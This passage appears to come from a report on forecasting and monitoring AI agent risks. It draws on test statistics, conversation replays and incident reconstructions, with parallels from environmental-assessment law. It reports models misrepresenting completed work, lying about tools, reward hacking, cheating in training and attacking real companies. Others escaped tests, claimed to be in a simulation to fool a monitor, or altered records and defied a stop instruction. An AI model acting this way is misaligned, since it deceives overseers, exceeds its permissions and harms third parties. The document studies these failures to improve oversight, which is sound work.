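|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

Less extreme queries add to the danger because there are so many of them. If the same curve describes all the queries, the average p is about 1.3 in a million. A test that collected one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a harmful answer, but a million queries after release would have about a 74 per cent chance of producing at least one. Using the rule of three, this developer could only have concluded that the rate of harmful answers was probably below 3 in 1,000.

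Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, although 72 per cent were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The estimated chances of harm were mostly tiny, so even large relative errors changed them by less than two percentage points on average.

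A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was wrong by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. An underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

The researchers also tried to forecast a model's behaviour. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical assistant, and had the model choose between two actions, one of which would give it more power or keep it from being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need the forecasts.

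Jones and colleagues concede that multiple-choice answers may not reflect behaviour in open-ended tasks. The UK institute's investigators later found such a gap when Mythos 5 acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person but attacked anyway. A forecast for agents should therefore use whole tasks, which take far longer to run than single answers. Running 1,000 scenarios 100 times each, at 20 hours a run, would occupy 10,000 agents for a little over eight days, compared with 250 days for three million clean runs. But 100 runs of a scenario will rarely detect misbehaviour that occurs much less than once in 100 runs, so the method needs at least ten scenarios in which the agent misbehaves now and then.

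In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to measure small probabilities with less computation. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version and collect answers from it. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in five. In 500 tries, the original would probably give no harmful answers, while the unsafe version would give about 100. Those 100 answers would have an average weight of 1/2,000, and 100 × 1/2,000 ÷ 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. On small open models, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling using a twentieth to a tenth as many answers. The method requires access to the model's internal activity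 and word probabilities, so outside testers of a closed model would depend on its developer.

Their work also shows that a single answer can be misleading. Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each complied with 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when asked once. Over 10,000 answers to each request, Llama complied at least once with 74 per cent of the requests and Qwen with 64 per cent.

### When users ask something else

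All these forecasts assume that people will send the released model the same kinds of query as the testers did. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the queries differ. In the example above, if one in 10,000 real queries belonged to a type that nobody tested, and half of those got a harmful answer, a million queries would produce about 50 harmful answers instead of 1.3. The fitted line would not show this increase, because it is based only on the tested queries.

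Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They could still predict the average and worst risk for new queries if those came from the same mix as the tested ones.

Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial, and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. They warn that attackers will adapt to the model and that customers will find new uses for more capable models. Updating the forecast helps with gradual changes, but when the first customer connects an agent to a payroll system, no earlier query represents that situation.

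### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has used real conversations to build its tests. Three of its researchers described these "production evaluations" in December 2025. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues then checked the resulting forecasts against real use. They take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and let the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counts the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour, which gives the forecast. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

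They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. They revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table gives seven of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
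| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and then acts as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted that this rate would fall, but it tripled, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

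Across three releases, most of the simulation's forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The simulation also predicted whether a rate would rise or fall better than OpenAI's older tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. In the 13 cases where both covered the same behaviour and the rate changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right in 12 and the older tests in seven.

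A developer could also assume that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues had planned to show that their simulation was more accurate than this assumption, but it wasn't on the overall measure they had chosen in advance. The simulation was closer to the actual rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer can't use this result to choose between the two methods before release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change. The simulation is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than for making fine adjustments to a known rate.

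Williams and colleagues traced the errors by having GPT-5.4 write new replies in conversations that users had already had with GPT-5.4. Because users had sent these messages to the same model, any remaining gap had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. These differences caused most of the large errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users ask from one chat model to the next therefore mattered less than the quality of the simulation, but the researchers warn against assuming that the same will hold when a release gives the model substantially new abilities.

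The simulation also avoids much of the problem of evaluation awareness. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified about 5 per cent of both the real and the simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of records from ordinary tests.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Simulation is harder for an agent, because its next step depends on files, websites and other systems that may have changed since the original conversation. Developers can rarely restore all of these exactly. If they connect an unreleased agent to the live systems instead, it could do the damage they are trying to predict. The UK institute's July test only narrowly avoided such damage.

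Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to imitate the tools. They started from about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with its coding agent, Codex. The imitating model could see the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. Another model then had to tell the simulated work from the real work. It mistook the simulation for the real record in 11.6 per cent of comparisons when the imitating model had none of these resources. With all of them, the rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

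A convincing simulation makes an accurate forecast more plausible but does not guarantee one. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own work in the simulation, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use. The researchers also made forecasts for GPT-5.5, but published no observed rates to compare with them. It is still unknown whether the method can predict how a new agent will behave.

A company with a purchasing agent could use a similar method before upgrading. It could replay last month's orders with the new version and simulated suppliers, and count how many orders the agent splits to avoid the approval limit. If the new version splits three times as many as the current one, the company will know before it upgrades. But the replay can't include a discount scheme that a supplier will introduce next month.

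Outsiders without private data can try a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated their chat forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts correctly identified the better-behaved of two models about 64 per cent of the time. No one has yet shown that public records would work as well for agents.

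All these simulations are likely to miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for this afterwards, an approach similar to importance sampling.

### Forecasting the next model's abilities

Simulation needs a finished model, but governments and developers often have to plan for models that no one has trained yet. Researchers disagree about how well anyone can predict what those models will be able to do.

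In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and it couldn't have been predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when scores rose sharply. If dangerous abilities emerge in the same way, developers can't predict them by testing earlier models.

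A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, at Stanford, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a five-digit answer earns a mark only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score 3 per cent. If its accuracy per digit rises to 80 and then 95 per cent, its score will rise to 33 and then 77 per cent. Steady improvement in the model can therefore look like a sudden jump in its score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the jump became a smooth curve.

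All-or-nothing scoring can still be the right measure of danger, because an incomplete break-in does no damage. An agent that must complete 20 steps will succeed 12 per cent of the time if each step is 90 per cent reliable, but 82 per cent of the time if each is 99 per cent reliable. Assessors who measure only completed attacks will be surprised by this rise, which they could have forecast by also tracking the individual steps. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument therefore offers a practical way to forecast abilities, provided that someone knows which steps to measure.

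Such forecasts have sometimes worked well. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The forecast covered one narrow skill that the company already knew how to measure.

For agents, evaluators often track the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and estimated it at about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February. At that pace the leading models would have reached about four hours by June 2026. That month METR (2026) estimated 71 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The long-run trend correctly predicted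 growth but greatly underestimated its speed, since even the bottom of the interval is about three times the forecast. Kwa and colleagues had noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, and a doubling every four months would have led to about 13 hours.

The new measurement is very uncertain, with an interval that runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR had excluded the attempts in which the model cheated, which left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider the figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. It relied instead on OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research.

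In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR aimed for an upper bound on the capabilities that OpenAI might reach. An upper bound can inform a safety decision without being exact, because if even the highest plausible ability is too low for a certain kind of harm, the assessor does not need to know the true level. But the evaluation did not cover the model's alignment, so it did not forecast what the model would choose to do.

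### Rebuilding an incident

After an incident, testers can recreate the circumstances and see which models would behave the same way. In the simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic built after its break-ins, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. With 150 runs, chance would usually shift each figure by no more than seven or eight points, so the newer models clearly did severe harm less often in this exercise.

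Anthropic nevertheless distrusts the absolute rates, partly because its AI auditor was trying to draw out misconduct under conditions that may be rare in real use. Some messages presented as human were also written by an AI and read that way, so some of the misconduct may reflect the agent's reasonable guess about the setting. Finally, AI graders classified the results, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate from a grader.

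A second technique starts from the record of the incident itself. Anthropic put newer models into the original runs just before the harmful action, and counted how often they declined to take the next step. The approximate results were:

| Run and moment | Original model held back | Opus 5 held back | Mythos 5.1 held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing harmful software | 23% | 100% | 85% |
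| Internal research model, about to engage its target's neighbours | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |

In replays of the second run, Opus 5 did no better than the model that caused the incident, so replaying only the first run would have wrongly suggested that it had solved the problem. The replays also covered only a single step, and each new model started from a long series of decisions made by another model, so they can't show whether the new model would have got into that situation by itself.

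Replays are better at testing explanations and fixes. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, so Anthropic tested what would have stopped it. In the unmodified replays, it acted against the company's website about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a registration record that showed an established business made almost no difference, at 67 per cent. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining activity was reading pages. An explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero.

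With Mythos 5, the same remedy lost much of its effect within a few steps. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder to stay within the named systems was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. This experiment gives good reason to doubt that such a rule would keep working if a developer put it only at the start of a task lasting hundreds of steps.

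The UK institute and Anthropic each investigated the July attack on a software project and published their results on 23 October 2026. AISI (2026) says it wanted to learn how alignment failures contributed to the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in another company's models, so the behaviour is less likely to be specific to Anthropic's training.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware that they were being tested. If training made the difference, the lower rates should largely carry over to real use, but if awareness did, customers could still see the old behaviour. More replays of the same kind cannot easily settle this, since a newer model may recognise those as tests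 too.

### Known and unknown behaviours

Testers can forecast how often a behaviour will occur only after they have named it and explained to a grader how to recognise it. To find behaviours that nobody has named, they have to set up varied situations and observe what the agent does without working from a fixed list of failures.

Lynch and colleagues used this kind of search in their 2026 audits of simulated workplaces. In one scenario, the founder of a failing company asked an agent to help with the final payments to investors. In some runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent investors misleading figures and altered the record of a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder. In another run, it discovered the problem, passed information from the founder's computer to a lawyer, and warned investors after the founder had told it to stop. That run would have passed a test that checked only for help with fraud,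 but a company would want to know that its agent might do this, whether or not the warning was justified.

The people or models doing the search can miss things too. Fröhling and colleagues showed seven senior specialists 85 risks that language models had generated for three speculative products, and the specialists added 19 more. Williams and colleagues also used their simulated conversations to search for new kinds of misbehaviour. Looking back, they found that the search would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But that was one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they could rule out only new kinds that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, and only by assuming that their auditing program would detect anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour just below that rate could still occur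 nearly 3,000 times in 100 million replies.

The methods therefore serve different levels of anticipation.

| Method | What it helps to anticipate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from the riskiest queries | Likelihood of a named behaviour at larger scale | Queries unlike those tested |
| Replaying real conversations | Likelihood of named behaviours, and some new kinds of common misbehaviour | Rare disasters, and uses that new tools make possible |
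| Extending trends in ability | Possible size of a harm | Whether the model will cause it |
| Rebuilding and replaying incidents | The path to a known harm, and which repairs might block it | How often the circumstances arise |
| Open-ended searches and brainstorming | Names of new kinds of harm | Likelihood |

Once someone has named a behaviour, measuring it can be quick. Anthropic had not closely tracked biased reasoning before it investigated the break-ins. It then wrote 12 scenarios, ran each five times per model, and scored its models going back to the Claude 4 series of May 2025. Most of the older models showed more biased reasoning than Mythos 5, so the company could have measured the problem before the incidents if it had known to look.

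## What is assessment worth when its predictions fail?

Some agents will misbehave in ways that no test or search found. An assessment that missed the behaviour may still have been worth making if it led someone to change the plan. For example, the company with the purchasing agent might want it to pay invoices as well. This would earn £200,000 a year if all went well, but there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would cause a loss of £400,000 instead. Going ahead without a test is worth £80,000 on average (0.8 × £200,000 − 0.2 × £400,000).

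Suppose a test finds the fault half the time and never gives a false alarm. If the company drops the plan whenever the test finds the fault, the average rises to £120,000, so the test is worth £40,000 even though it misses half of all faults. Even a perfect test would be worth nothing if managers went ahead whatever the result.

### The duty to take a hard look

American courts judge environmental assessments mainly by whether officials considered the consequences, and hardly at all by whether the forecasts were right. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a planned ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. The state's game department warned that the local herd of some 30,000 mule deer could shrink by more than half, while the Forest Service expected a fall of about 15 per cent. The Forest Service summarised the state's view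 in its impact statement and then approved a resort with 16 lifts.

The court found the statement adequate. NEPA requires an agency to take a "hard look" at the consequences, but it "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could have lawfully approved the resort even if it had expected every deer to disappear.

The court still thought the procedure would almost certainly affect decisions, because officials would have the information before they committed any money, and so would everyone else. Most of the harm to the deer would have come from private building around the resort, which only state and local governments could control, and the statement gave them time to act. The resort was never built, so nobody learned which forecast was better.

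The court also ruled that an agency must discuss mitigation but need not have a finished plan for it, so an assessment can still rely on untested promises like those that made the forecasts for American mines inaccurate. An agency also does not have to analyse the worst case. Federal rules required this until 1986, when the White House council dropped the requirement, partly because anyone can invent a worse case by adding one more failure. Agencies still had to use credible science to describe remote but severe harms, which surely included a blowout like the Deepwater Horizon's.

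In 2025 the Supreme Court gave agencies more freedom in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah after publishing 3,600 pages of analysis, but had not fully studied the extra drilling and refining that the railway would bring. An appeals court threw out the approval, and the Supreme Court reversed. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), a Harvard Law Review comment on the case, explains that judges must now defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how much detail to include. Agencies need not study the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones. An approval can also stand despite a deficient impact statement, unless there is reason to believe that a fuller one might have led the agency to refuse. The opinion, excerpted in the law firm Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference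 to Administration* (2025), calls NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock".

Three justices reached the same result on narrower grounds. They reasoned that the board could not lawfully have refused the railway because of the effects of drilling or refining the oil, so studying those effects could not have changed its decision. The same reasoning applies in the invoice example, where a test that cannot change the plan is worth nothing. But it leaves out the other readers whom the court had valued in 1989, such as the officials who regulate the oil wells. It is also hard to know whether a fuller study would have changed a decision until someone has done the study.

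Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, counts 18 Supreme Court cases under NEPA and notes that the environmental side has lost every one. The law can still delay projects, though delay is a crude way to influence their design. The Utah railway lost in the appeals court, and construction had still not begun three and a half years after the board approved it.

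### Critics inside and outside

In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor explained how a duty to write reports could change what officials do. Taylor studied the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams. To write their impact statements, both agencies had to employ biologists and other specialists whose priorities differed from the engineers'. Outside groups could read the statements and sue, so the engineers had a reason to listen to colleagues who could tell them what a critic would attack. Taylor concluded that the process did alter agencies' decisions. Lynton Caldwell, a professor who had helped to design NEPA, had argued this for years, but Taylor was more persuasive, having had no part in creating the law.

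If Taylor is right, the value of an assessment depends less on accurate forecasts than on having one critic inside the organisation and another outside who can put pressure on it. OpenAI had only internal critics when its expert testers felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly off. Nobody outside the company could read their comments before the launch, and OpenAI overruled the testers.

Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, gives two goals for private companies' assessments of their own algorithms: to make designers think about harm early, and to leave a record of what they decided and why. Selbst expects the first to succeed only in companies that want to do more than comply with the law. The record is worthwhile whatever the company's motives, because legislators and the public know too little about how companies build these systems to write good rules.

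A longer draft of the article, *An Institutional View of AIAs* (2021), warns that companies will treat the assessment as a form to fill in if the law only punishes them for skipping it. It describes a cleverer incentive, which the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen found in NEPA. Because a full impact statement is so expensive, applicants adopt protective measures that officials already accept so they can qualify for a much shorter review. These measures improve the project before anyone has made a detailed forecast.

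The draft also cites a review of social impact assessment, a related practice that studies a project's effects on communities. According to the review, people see these assessments at best as a way to make small improvements, and at worst as a feeble attempt to make the project look legitimate. Snap's early DPIAs for My AI fit the harsher description, since four versions in a row recorded a high risk to teenagers and marked it as accepted. But the English contact-tracing programme cut its planned storage of personal data from 20 years to eight as soon as lawyers asked for a reason. Questioning from outside may explain why the two cases differ.

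### A wrong forecast and a good outcome

*Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EIA* (Noble and Storey, 2004) describes Hibernia, an oil platform that a consortium built in Newfoundland in the 1990s. The project met its social aims although its forecasts were badly wrong. Residents and planners feared that construction workers would overwhelm the small communities near the site, as had happened in energy booms in Alaska and the western United States. The builders therefore set up a self-contained camp for up to 1,500 workers and planned from the outset how to enlarge it.

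The forecast for 1994, the busiest year, was 2,265 jobs, but the actual number was 4,019. Because the camp could grow, the communities still avoided the disruption they had feared. This judgement comes partly from Storey's earlier research. If it is right, identifying the harm was enough, because the remedy did not depend on an accurate estimate.

The builders of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England also underestimated the size of their workforce, and the result was worse. Researchers monitored the social effects carefully, but the measures for managing the workforce were poor. In the first five months of 1990 the researchers counted 250 criminal offences, mostly related to alcohol, compared with 309 in all of 1989, so the monthly rate nearly doubled.

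Noble and Storey conclude that follow-up should ask whether a project has achieved its environmental aims and treat forecast accuracy as secondary. They point out that companies gain little from checking old predictions, and that the checks seldom work. Hibernia's assessors made 86 predictions that looked testable after revisions, but the monitoring data were good enough to audit only eight.

This advice is sensible for the manager of one project but poor for a whole industry. American mining consultants repeated the same errors for thirty years because no one compared their forecasts with what happened in the streams. Noble and Storey would leave such comparisons to government and university scientists, who would still need the companies' cooperation and data.

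### Adaptive management

Environmental managers can plan for their predictions to be wrong. In adaptive management, which the ecologist C. S. Holling and colleagues developed in the 1970s, managers decide how much change is acceptable, monitor what happens, and alter the operation when the results are bad. The company with the purchasing agent could likewise review the agent's orders each week and tighten its permissions if more orders fell just below £10,000.

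Canada's first diamond mine, Ekati, is one of Noble and Storey's better examples. The assessors based most of their biological and physical predictions on a single field season, so those predictions could easily have been wrong. The mine's 1996 approval required an independent watchdog to check the company's monitoring. The watchdog drew attention to problems such as falling oxygen under the winter ice, and helped the company improve its monitoring programme. The mine harmed wolverines at first, and the company then dealt with the problem. Observers had identified no other significant harm by 2002, but production had begun only in 1998.

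The Rabbit Lake uranium mine in Saskatchewan shows that a lot of data can be of little use. Over two decades, its owner collected about 7,000 samples of air, water, plants and fish. But it changed its method of testing fish three times and threw away two years of results because of poor quality control. Staff who went to inspect vegetation plots they had marked out in 1979 could not find them. In 1993, a review panel judged that the monitoring programme fell below professional standards.

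These are single cases, and the wider record is discouraging. In 2007 the fisheries scientist Carl Walters reviewed more than 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most had failed in the sense that nobody carried out the planned experiments, and the few that went ahead had serious problems with monitoring. Walters blamed a shortage of money for monitoring, weak leadership and decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty. EIANZ warns that adaptive management needs strong management, well-targeted monitoring and effective responses.

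AI developers have one advantage over the owners of Rabbit Lake, who could not go back and test the fish of 1982 by a better method. A developer that invents a better test can run it on its old models, as Anthropic did when it scored models from May 2025 onwards for biased reasoning.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can limit the damage from a bad forecast by releasing a system in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, beginning with the smallest, and looked for misuse before releasing each larger one. Anthropic later gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies first.

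Suppose an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks. If the developer releases it to everyone at once, and customers give it a million tasks before the first weekly review, it will do this about 100 times. The developer could instead allow 10,000 tasks in the first week, 100,000 in the second and a million in the third, and stop at the end of any week in which it discovers a case.

| | If the developer notices every case | If it notices one case in ten |
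|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping after the first week | 63% | 10% |
| Expected harmful cases with staged release | About 5 | About 43 |
| Expected harmful cases with full release | About 100 | About 100 |

Most of the benefit is lost when monitoring is poor, because the developer takes a first week with few reported problems as a good sign. It is also lost when the first users differ from later ones. For example, OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o on a small group of users, who liked it.

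The stages can begin before anyone outside the company has the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company noticed signs of cheating while training Mythos Preview, which was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer in its code. Anthropic returned to a version from three days earlier and changed the training tasks. Losing three days is a small setback compared with recalling a product. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review makes sense because an agent can do real damage from inside the company.

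When a developer releases a model for download in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, it cannot undo any stage, and staging only delays public access to the full model.

### When to assess again

In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council*, a 1989 case about a dam in Oregon, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency must supplement its environmental impact statement if new information shows significant effects that it has not considered and the government still has major action to take. The Army Corps of Engineers had decided that the new information about the dam did not meet this test, and the court let that decision stand.

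The second condition suits dams, since there is little point in reconsidering a site after the valley is under water. For an agent running on its developer's servers there is nearly always something left to decide, because the developer can restrict or withdraw it on any day. The harder part is noticing that the moment has come. A company can make this easier by writing down the triggers in advance, for example:

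- someone connects the agent to a new tool or gives it wider permissions
- the developer replaces the underlying model
- the agent passes a test of ability that the original assessment assumed it would fail
- an incident occurs, or a measure such as the share of orders just below the approval limit rises sharply.

Anthropic had relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test, and nobody had verified that it worked. The company now asks that, before every hacking evaluation, outside testers check that the agent has no unintended way out and have the model itself try to escape under close supervision.

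### Monitoring and reporting by law

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Providers will have to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. Article 73 will also require them to report serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights. They must report as soon as they establish that their system probably contributed, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, but providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents.

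California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the European system will work well for agents. The cause of an incident may lie in the model, a tool, the customer's settings or a combination, and the evidence may be spread across several companies. Providers of high-risk systems must investigate an incident, but the Act does not specifically require them to report what they find. Regulators also get most of their information before release, when the least is known. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that one central body pool the information the authorities collect, which would help to reveal a fault that appears once in each of twenty countries.

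The deadlines also have the weakness that they start only when a company learns of an incident. On their own, they give companies a reason not to look for incidents, since a company that doesn't find any can't report them late. Article 72 partly makes up for this by requiring providers to look.

### Seven months unnoticed

Anthropic took seven months to find the January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first search, in July, missed the break-in because it covered only tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic had asked METR, an outside organisation, to investigate, and it found the break-in in August while collecting documents for METR, before that investigation began.

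In the wider search of 481 million records that followed, an automatic filter first picked out 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then read those. A person who spent one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years, so a search on this scale has to rely on AI. The filter would miss any incident that left no such signs, and an AI reviewer can be misled, as Anthropic's monitor was when it accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation.

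The company had been monitoring its staff's coding agents for months, but it admits that this monitoring had left out evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran. For these, it had generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Sampling can easily miss rare events. A reviewer who reads a random 1 per cent of the records has about a 7 per cent chance of seeing any of the seven runs in which Claude broke into real systems.

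Finding a problem also doesn't help if people dismiss it. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10 per cent of them, including some that rewarded cheating. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automatic monitors as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use for longer.

### Safety cases and resident assessors

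OpenAI's November 2026 announcement also introduced safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Unlike a list of test results, it must include an explanation of how the evidence supports the conclusion and what assumptions that relies on. A safety case for the purchasing agent might be that no failure can cost more than £50,000 a month, because the bank blocks payments above that total and the agent cannot change the limit. Readers then know which assumptions to challenge, and if someone later gives the agent a second bank account, they can easily see that the argument no longer holds.

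British regulators required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, but the method has since failed badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that they had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for so long, and had treated the work as paperwork. A developer that writes a safety case for a model it already wants to sell faces the same temptation to assume the model is safe.

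Outside assessors can act as the critic that Taylor thought an organisation needed. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees' and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. OpenAI followed in November, making agreements with four organisations, including METR. Assessors at both companies can publish their own conclusions, although the companies can remove some confidential information and OpenAI can ask for delays. The comparison with bank examiners overstates the assessors' power, which comes from a contract rather than the law.

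The quality of their work will depend on what they can access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to keep a log of incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR is asking for more of the work it does itself, but the Hugging Face investigators did lack some of this access.

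Regulators are unlikely to be able to do this work instead in the near future. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, whose work ranged from robotics to enforcement. METR had 30 staff, who worked almost entirely on the risks of agents, and it paid its engineers several times as much.

### Harm that is over before anyone looks

Hugging Face found that the agents had taken about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds. A person spending 30 seconds on each action would have needed six days and nights to check them all. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would have started after the attack had ended.

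OpenAI says it can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. At the pace of the July attack, the agents would take about three more actions in that time. But someone or something has to give the order, and the delay in July came almost entirely from not knowing there was anything to stop. Anthropic has tried to remove the human from that step. Its new monitor blocks an attempt to break out of a test before the action runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. In trials it reliably caught the behaviour from the company's own incidents, but it is unknown how well it catches attacks that look different.

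For ordinary losses, a company can calculate what late detection costs. If a new version of the purchasing agent breaks the approval rule five times a day and each breach costs £3,000, the company loses £15,000 a day. It loses £30,000 if a manager notices after two days, and more than £1 million if the fault goes unnoticed for ten weeks, which is how long Anthropic took to discover the false murder tip.

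Other harms cannot be undone, however quickly someone notices them. A company cannot make a stolen customer list secret again, and without backups it cannot restore records that an agent deletes. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the AI Act's rules on human oversight for assuming that people can follow an agent's actions as they happen, and stop or undo them. Safeguards against irreversible harm, such as a spending cap, a withheld permission or required human approval, have to be in place before the agent acts.

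### Who should have to prove what?

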